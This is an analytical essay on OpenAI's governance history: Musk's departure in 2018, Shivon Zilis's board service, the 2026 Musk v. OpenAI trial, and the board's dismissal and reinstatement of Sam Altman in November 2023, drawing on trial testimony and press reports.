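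The documents from 2017 support part of each account. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer notes of the call this quote came from, in which he asked how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose. The notes, his email on board seats and the company he registered make it hard to argue that he opposed a for-profit on principle.

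But Musk had some reason to doubt his co-founders' candour. In early October, through Zilis, he asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would stay for a time and not recruit colleagues if they left. They considered this but never agreed. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew of this preference, and that Brockman was worrying about a promise he then declined to make. This reading of the whole entry is plausible, although by 2026 Brockman had a strong incentive to offer it.

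Brockman and Sutskever would not form a company under Musk's control, and Brockman thought forming one without him would first take "a very nasty fight". They discussed removing Musk from the board but, according to OpenAI, decided against it on moral grounds and tried to raise donations instead.

Musk proposed instead that OpenAI join Tesla, which he said would immediately bring a budget of a billion dollars. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to a smaller plan, in which Tesla would buy a chip company for OpenAI's benefit, because Tesla had to serve its shareholders and OpenAI did not. A full merger would have made that conflict permanent and given Musk control, since he was Tesla's chief executive. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that its board was "very weak". He said he would either become much more involved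 or reduce his role to almost nothing. In early February he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", and called it exactly right.

The others refused, and Musk left the board that month. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. At a farewell meeting, he told staff that he would pursue AGI at Tesla.

Musk's departure left four directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2019 they and the directors who had joined since created a for-profit subsidiary that capped its investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and no founder had a majority of the board's votes. The subsidiary let OpenAI raise billions of dollars without giving anyone the control Musk had asked for, which suggests that OpenAI had not needed to accept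 his terms to raise capital.

### Shivon Zilis as a director

Zilis joined the board in 2020 at Altman's invitation. She had started as an unpaid adviser to OpenAI, where she met Musk, and had gone on to work for him at SpaceX, Tesla and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. During the 2017 talks she regularly told Musk and his staff what the other founders had said to her. When Musk left, she asked whether he would prefer her to stay close and friendly "to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself. He chose to have her stay close.

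In 2021 Zilis had twins with Musk, and the two agreed to keep this confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story. Brockman, however, testified that he learned of it from news reports. He said that she had earlier denied any romantic relationship and then described the arrangement as IVF and entirely platonic. Some directors wanted her to leave, but Brockman said that he and Altman persuaded them that she could keep her dealings with Musk separate from OpenAI. She left in 2023, after Musk started xAI.

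Zilis was a non-employee director. Her independence is harder to judge, because the usual tests cover ties to a company and its managers, and Musk was by then neither a manager nor a director of OpenAI. If Nasdaq's rule had applied to a nonprofit, her relationship with Musk would probably have fallen only under its general clause, which leaves the decision to the other directors. They considered the matter in 2022, but only because the press had forced the disclosure. Two of the executives she was supposed to oversee then argued for her to keep her seat, which gave her a reason to be grateful to them as well.

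The evidence on whether these ties affected Zilis's conduct as a director is mixed. She testified that she did not discuss her board work with Musk. An OpenAI lawyer said outside the court that her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did". The clearest record of her doing so dates from before she joined the board. In 2023 she voted for the $10 billion Microsoft investment that Musk now calls the theft of a charity, which suggests she was not acting for him. By her own account, she did not simply defer to management either. She testified that a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests, had come "super out of left field" and worried her. Both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal.

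### The trial and what it left undecided

By the time the jury deliberated, Musk's two remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a particular charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring reversed. A complete win could have changed who ran OpenAI, which Musk had failed to do in 2017.

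The defendants answered that Musk had attached no conditions to the $38 million he gave, and that he sued only after he had a competing company. The two sides also disputed Altman's honesty, and Musk's lawyers used testimony about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Because Musk filed in August 2024, the first claim had to date from roughly August 2021 or later, and the second from roughly August 2022 or later. To meet these limits, he had testified that Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 did not breach the trust, and that the nonprofit was "looted" only in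 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which the judge had called "a toss-up" in 2025 (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). They also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had put their own interests ahead of the nonprofit's, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. The verdict therefore gives a nonprofit's directors no guidance on how far they may go in moving its work into a company in which some of them own shares.

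Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has since said the court affirmed the verdict. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says an appeal would probably concern only when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. It also says the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that two state attorneys general, who unlike Musk do not run a competing company, already oversee how the nonprofit uses its assets.

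## OpenAI, 2023: how an evenly split board dismissed its chief executive

After Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018, outsiders gradually joined the board of the nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit company. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other six were non-employee directors. Three of them left by mid-July, and the board did not replace them. In November the three remaining non-employee directors joined Sutskever to dismiss Altman, who returned to the job within days.

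Much of the evidence about how the directors dismissed Altman comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which most of the people involved testified under oath. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on their accusations against Altman.

### From nine directors to six

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Reid Hoffman stepped down in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and had children with him, resigned in March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. That left Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

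If every director votes and a simple majority decides, the departures had these effects:

| | Directors | Majority | Outsiders | Executives the outsiders needed | Could D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever win together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 0 | No, 4–5 |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No, 4–4 |
| After Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes, 4–3 |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes, 4–2 |

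Until Hurd left in July, the outside directors could have outvoted the executives. After that, they needed one executive to join them. But the four people who eventually dismissed Altman had enough votes from March onwards. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The four would still have had a majority if one had stayed, but not if two had. A seventh director might still have warned Altman or persuaded the others to wait.

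Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for "at least a year", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his questioning by lawyers in October 2025. He objected to the word "planning", because for most of that time the idea had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures created that majority, although he could not remember who had left.

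This count differs from the one in the table. Six of the nine directors at the start of the year were outsiders, so Sutskever would have had plenty of potential allies if only employment mattered. But he evidently thought several of them would side with Altman. Zilis was probably friendly to Altman, since she sent him a message of support when the board dismissed him.

Altman may have helped cause two of the departures. A reader's comment below Loeber's timeline cites a report by the news site Semafor that he forced Hoffman out. In February 2023 Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's AI effort had become well known. According to a summary of the trial exhibits, she sent the text on the day Altman called to tell her she had to resign. If both accounts are right, Altman pushed out two of the directors who might have protected him. He had a respectable reason in each case,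 because Hoffman was investing in other AI companies and Musk was starting one.

The remaining outsiders had ties of their own. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's models and competed with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Toner had also worked at Open Philanthropy, whose founder, Holden Karnofsky, had left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer went through the connections between Toner and Anthropic one by one with Sutskever.

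If Nasdaq's rule had applied, it would have limited payments between Quora and OpenAI, but it sets no fixed limit on running a competing product or sharing an advisory board. Independence rules mainly guard against directors who have a reason to protect the chief executive, and none of these ties gave the three outsiders such a reason. Altman's supporters could still use the ties to question the outsiders' motives, with fairly good reason in D'Angelo's case.

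### The search for directors and the dispute over Toner's article

The nonprofit's board chose its own new members. A candidate needed four votes if all six directors took part, so the executives and the outsiders could each block the other group's choice. Loeber wondered whether a deadlock had kept the seats empty. The same reader replied that it had, citing reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal of a stalemate over nominations.

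A seventh director would have given a 4–3 majority to whichever group the director joined. With that majority, the outsiders could have dismissed Altman without any executive's vote.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever did not recall the criticism, but he remembered that the article praised Anthropic. He found this strange, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her leaving the board with Altman, and possibly others, and testified that he had supported it "at least at one point".

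If Toner had left, the three executives would have been a majority of the five remaining directors and could have chosen new ones without any outsider's agreement. But Toner probably would not have left willingly, and removing her would have required the votes of all three executives and either D'Angelo or McCauley. McCauley's opinion was therefore important. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Altman had misstated her opinion.

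Toner made the same complaint more generally. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes her as saying the directors worried that Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted. The accusation about McCauley's view was perhaps the easiest for the outsiders to check, because McCauley knew what she thought and they only had to ask each other what Altman had said.

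It is odd that Sutskever supported Toner's departure in the same season that he worked with her against Altman. He did not say which came first. He may have thought that a director should not publish such an article, regardless of his view of Altman. Her departure would not have ended his chance to remove Altman, because he, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been three of the five remaining directors. It would have made Altman safer only if Sutskever had then voted for new directors whom Altman wanted.

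### What the outside directors say they were not told

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined in 2018 because she believed it could resist pressure from investors. But this depended on the managers keeping the board informed, and she testified that by 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

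The best-known example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner found out about from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis gave a similar account and said that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern. Zilis had reasons to help Musk's case, but Toner had no such tie to him.

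Not telling the board about a launch is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false statement would be. Managers normally decide when to release a product, and directors who want advance notice can require it. But OpenAI's board was responsible for a mission to develop AI safely, and it could hardly judge whether a release served that mission after the public had it.

The directors were also concerned about Altman's financial interests. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) lists Altman's ownership stake in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, among the subjects on which he allegedly lied or omitted information. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer challenged him at the trial for not mentioning an indirect interest. Directors need to know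 about such interests to decide when a chief executive should stay out of a negotiation or a vote.

The accusations about safety reviews are more serious. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, interviewed dozens of participants for a book about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, dates one of the disputed statements about safety approvals to the winter of 2022. According to TBPN Digest (2025), another summary of Hagey's account, directors discovered that Altman had misrepresented the safety approvals for additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and had not told them about a test Microsoft ran in India. TechCrunch describes the use of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

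Another dispute concerned whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that assessed models before release. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need this review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she called Altman's statement false. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in question, and that his account differed from Altman's.

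This accusation has better support than most, because Murati heard Altman's statement herself and then asked someone who should have known. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed the accusation was true and had no evidence of his own about it.

### Murati's complaints and Sutskever's memo

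Murati had been complaining about Altman's management for more than a year. In a document dated September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that constant panic and changing priorities were causing chaos. She objected that OpenAI's main goal was to reach $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not care how it got there. She also asked to hear his concerns about her work from him rather than from others.

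At the trial she said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had sometimes deceived her. But she said her concerns were entirely about management, and Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying her issue with Altman was not about safety. She wanted him to remain chief executive.

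Murati talked to the outside directors in 2023 and gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's earlier career. She supplied much of the evidence for dismissing Altman but did not want the board to dismiss him. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

Sutskever first approached Toner, then spoke to D'Angelo and McCauley. After some of these conversations, one or more of the three asked him for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed.

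Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where his claims came from and whether he had checked them:

| What Sutskever wrote | His source | Whom he did not ask |
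|---|---|---|
| Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, recounting a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety review | Murati, including screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Material from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between them |
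| Altman told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would run | Sutskever's own experience | |

When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had opposed it, although in 2023 he had thought he knew.

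Some of the memo concerned weak management more than lying. For instance, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had set conditions that he run all of OpenAI's research and that Brockman be fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, and thought he should have refused outright. An indecisive chief executive might well have done the same without deceiving anyone.

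The memo also suggested that the directors speak to several other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether they had done so and never discussed it with them, so the three outsiders may have checked more than he knew. They had also dealt with Altman for years, so they were not relying on the memo alone.

The claims may still be true. Murati has since repeated the claim about the safety review under oath, and Sutskever said he had learned nothing that changed his view of Altman. He did say he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but now regarded it as a reason to investigate further.

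Secrecy probably made such an investigation harder. If the directors had interviewed half a dozen employees, one of them might have told Altman, who could then have tried to win over a director. But the directors needed only one vote from the executives, which they had as long as Sutskever did not change his mind. They might have reduced the risk by hiring a law firm to interview witnesses quickly and in confidence. OpenAI commissioned such a review only after the dismissal.

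### Altman's replies

Altman rejected the accusations at the trial, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

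Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", Wang reports. He criticised how the directors had handled his removal, calling it an "incredible betrayal".

Misunderstanding could explain some of the evidence. Two people who heard different things from a busy chief executive may each have misread a vague answer. Altman might also have assumed that the directors did not expect advance notice of ChatGPT. The safety review is harder to explain this way, because Murati described a specific statement about what the legal department had decided. The innocent explanations are that she misheard Altman or that he misunderstood the lawyers. Both are possible, but Altman's general denial did little to show which had happened.

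The witnesses had interests too. Murati and Sutskever had both founded competing AI companies by the time they testified, and Toner and McCauley had lost their seats when Altman returned. But Sutskever estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company. Murati's 2022 complaints and Sutskever's memo also predate the lawsuit, so neither of them invented their criticism to help Musk in court. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because so much of the memo came from Murati.

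### Sutskever as co-founder, subordinate and director

Sutskever could help the outside directors partly because, as an insider, he worked with Altman and his senior staff, while they had other jobs and attended board meetings. He and Murati gave them information that Altman had not. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, a strict board learns little because the chief executive stops sharing information. OpenAI's outside directors avoided this problem by going to other executives.

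But Sutskever also worked for Altman and had a grievance against him. Altman had reportedly upset Sutskever that autumn by promoting Pachocki, the colleague in the last row of the table, to director of research. Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Scott was writing for a company that wanted stability at OpenAI, and a personal conflict does not mean that Sutskever was wrong. But it gave him a reason to believe the worst of Altman, and so more need to check what Murati told him.

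As a director, he then voted on his own complaint. In an ordinary workplace dispute, the person who complains and gathers the evidence would not usually help to decide the outcome as well. He may have had no choice if he wanted Altman to go, but this depends on the voting rule. Under Delaware's default rule, which requires a majority of the directors present, the possibilities at a full meeting were:

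| What Sutskever does | Directors present | Votes required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to dismiss Altman | 6 | 4 | Passes, 4–2 |
| Votes against | 6 | 4 | Fails, 3–3 |
| Stays but abstains | 6 | 4 | Fails, 3–2 |
| Leaves the room | 5 | 3 | Passes, 3–2 |

Under that rule, Sutskever could have given his evidence, answered questions and left, and the outsiders would still have won. Three people who did not work for Altman would then have made the decision. But Altman and Brockman could have blocked the vote by leaving too, because the three remaining directors would have been one short of the default quorum for a six-member board. If OpenAI's own rules required a majority of all directors, the outsiders would have needed Sutskever's vote.

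Sutskever's seat therefore made the dismissal possible, whether he voted or only declined to defend Altman. If he had been chief scientist without a seat, the board would have had five members, and the three outsiders could have dismissed Altman alone and still heard Sutskever as a witness. That comparison weakens the case for giving a dissenting executive a vote, at least when the outsiders already agree. The seat did give Sutskever some protection, since Altman could not have removed him from the board without other directors' support.

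Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". At the trial he described the dismissal as a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last attempt. He had thought about it for a year and spent months gathering evidence, but he had used that time to work out whether a majority was possible, and the three outsiders had much less time to test what he told them. He had also not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, so the four directors had little experience of working together on anything this difficult.

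### The vote

Field reports that on 16 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. By default, Delaware law requires directors to agree unanimously when they act without a meeting. Four signatures out of six would therefore have been enough only if the four had also voted at a valid meeting or OpenAI's own rules allowed a majority to act without one.

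The board carried out the decision the next day, Friday 17 November. According to Brockman's account in Fortune (2023), Sutskever had asked Altman to a meeting, which all the directors except Brockman attended. They told Altman that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Minutes later, in a second meeting, they removed Brockman, the chair, from the board, which left only the four people who had signed. Unlike the directors of a company with shareholders, they could take away Altman's seat as well as his job.

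Fan and Nguyen quote the board's public announcement in a law journal article. The board said it had followed "a deliberative review process" and found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its work and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement did not mention the safety reviews, the Startup Fund or the memo.

Altman testified that he was completely shocked, according to Lopatto (2026). He told the directors that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it". They answered that it was too late to stop.

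## OpenAI, November 2023: why the dismissal did not last

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 then made up OpenAI's entire board, and no shareholder could vote them out. Five days later, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four had lost their seats. They backed down without a court order or a vote against them, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

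### The weekend after the vote

The public announcement gave no example of Altman's alleged lack of candour. Over the weekend, according to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), the company told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its finances, safety or security. The company blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the directors. Greg Brockman, the president, lost his board seat and his position as chair on Friday and promptly resigned from the company.

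Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on its board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard of the dismissal a minute before the public did, according to *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Nadella later testified that a director should have contacted him first, Courthouse News reports.

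Mira Murati, the new interim chief executive, did not defend the directors' decision, though they may have assumed she would because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had reason to blame someone else for the outcome, but Murati's own messages support her account. Field reports that Murati texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

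As interim chief executive, Murati also tried to bring Altman and Brockman back in different jobs. On the night of Sunday 19 November, the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Staff later complained that the directors had removed her against the company's interests. According to Toner, Murati had refused to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

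The directors were less settled than their public statements suggested. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one of them Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors, was trying to get his colleagues to agree on an arrangement, but Altman and Nadella told him it would not work. That Sunday the board said in a second statement that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", but it still gave no examples.

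### The talks with Anthropic

That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's chief scientist recalls Toner telling the board that Anthropic had been proposed as a merger partner that would take over OpenAI's leadership. The directors then held a call with the Amodeis, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner.

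Toner disputes this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, where she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that the others had not supported a merger. Her denial about the call conflicts with Sutskever's testimony less than it appears to. *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* says he identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The Decoder reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board had made the approach, which any of the directors could have done.

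The second disagreement may be about what counts as support. Toner testified that she had thought appointing Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. A colleague who hated the idea could easily have heard her willingness to consider it as enthusiasm. AOL's *OpenAI Chaos* adds that OpenAI's entire executive team was threatening to resign.

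Microsoft might have been able to stop a merger anyway. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, discovered a provision in its 2019 deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block mergers. It is unclear whether the provision still applied in 2023, and Sutskever did not know what obstacles Anthropic had raised. But the directors were now considering a competitor's chief executive for a job they had expected Murati to do.

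### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

By Monday 20 November Nadella had committed to hiring Altman at Microsoft and said anyone else who left OpenAI was welcome too. OpenAI's employees, starting with Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. That evening Confino reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed, or about 93%. Field gives a later total of more than 750 signatures, so OpenAI probably had slightly more staff than Confino thought.

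Sutskever signed as well. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, and he testified that he changed his mind because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". He also held vested shares worth about $4 billion, according to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit cited in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Sutskever said he had not been concerned about losing the shares. His fear for the company and his financial interest both gave him reason to support Altman's return, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

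After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley still had three of the board's four votes, enough for a majority. But they had lost the only director who worked at OpenAI, who had also written the main memo against Altman. One more defection would have split the board 2–2 and left it unable to decide anything.

Employees did not always sign the letter out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms.

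### Why the threat worked

Employees who threaten to resign usually risk their salary and the value of any shares they hold in the company. Microsoft's offer covered the salaries, but the shares were worth far more. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's stake, or $29 billion with it. Across 750 people, the lower figure averages about $33 million each, though the amounts must have varied enormously.

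Employees' shares would keep their value only if OpenAI kept its staff and investors, so having that much at stake did not necessarily give them a reason to stay. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to make an investment that would have let employees sell shares. Farrow and Marantz report that it put the investment on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. The dismissal therefore threatened employees' wealth even if they did nothing.

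Each employee's best choice also depended on what the others did. Someone who stayed while most colleagues left would own shares in a company with few researchers. If nearly everyone signed the letter and the directors gave in, the share sale could go ahead. If hardly anyone signed, those who had signed could still stay. So signing made sense for almost anyone who expected colleagues to sign, whatever they thought of Altman.

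Microsoft never had to show whether it would have paid. The lower estimate was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and it might have offered much less. But the directors could not safely assume the staff were bluffing, because OpenAI needed them to build and run its models the next morning.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity and made contingency plans to hire staff, Wang reports. According to The American Bazaar, he also said he had been very worried that employees were "all going to leave en masse", which would have been bad for both companies. His account is plausible, but Microsoft's offer of jobs made the departure he feared much easier. Microsoft could also have withheld computing power, as Confino pointed out, so it had considerable influence without demanding anything.

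### The terms of Altman's return

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. GeekWire published the names after the court released them. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested William Gordon, one of the Kleiner Perkins partners in the Zynga case, but withdrew the suggestion when Nadella noted Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

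He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman evidently wanted Microsoft's agreement. That evening Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" to risk. Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but told the Microsoft executives that he would accept it, and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

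The directors agreed that day to rehire Altman and Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* dates Altman's return to five days after his removal, which was 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Farrow and Marantz report that the departing directors had made an independent investigation a condition of leaving.

Altman got his job back, but he and Brockman lost their board seats. The new board had three members, all outsiders, one of whom had voted to dismiss Altman. Formally, this board could dismiss him more easily than the old one could, because it needed no executive's vote. But the staff and Microsoft had just shown how they might respond to another dismissal, and Altman had helped to choose two of the three members.

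### Whether a different board could have won

The governance experts MacLellan interviewed mostly blamed poor process. They criticised the directors for excluding the chair, surprising investors and announcing the dismissal on a Friday afternoon. Some of this was hard to avoid, since a warning to Brockman or Microsoft would probably have reached Altman. But the directors could have secured a successor. They announced Murati's appointment without knowing whether she would defend the dismissal, then spent the weekend looking for someone else while Altman's supporters organised. This probably did more harm than the timing of the announcement.

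The board made matters worse by staying silent about its reasons. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. According to The Decoder, which cites Business Insider, Sutskever offered staff two possible reasons: Altman had given two people the same project, or had told two directors different things about the same employee. Employees were understandably unsatisfied. The directors had more serious accusations, including that Altman had made false statements about safety reviews, but publishing them might have exposed Murati as a source.

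Even so, fuller disclosure might not have saved the decision. The two executives who knew the case best both signed the letter asking for Altman's return. Murati had texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and Sutskever had written 52 pages of reasons himself. Other employees, who had heard none of these reasons, might have reacted differently, but they too had shares to worry about.

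Inexperience helps to explain why the directors did not foresee any of this. Sutskever blamed it for the rushed process. Nadella called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and told the court that the new board had needed "the right sort of maturity". More experienced directors might have asked before voting how staff would react, or waited until the share sale had closed and employees depended less on Altman for their money. But not all the directors were novices, since D'Angelo ran a company.

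A board with this structure may also have been unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's investors had no votes, so they could influence the company only through money, computing power and jobs. "They have a lot to say because they provide the capital," Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino. But the same structure protected the directors from being voted out, and that protection lasted until they agreed to leave.

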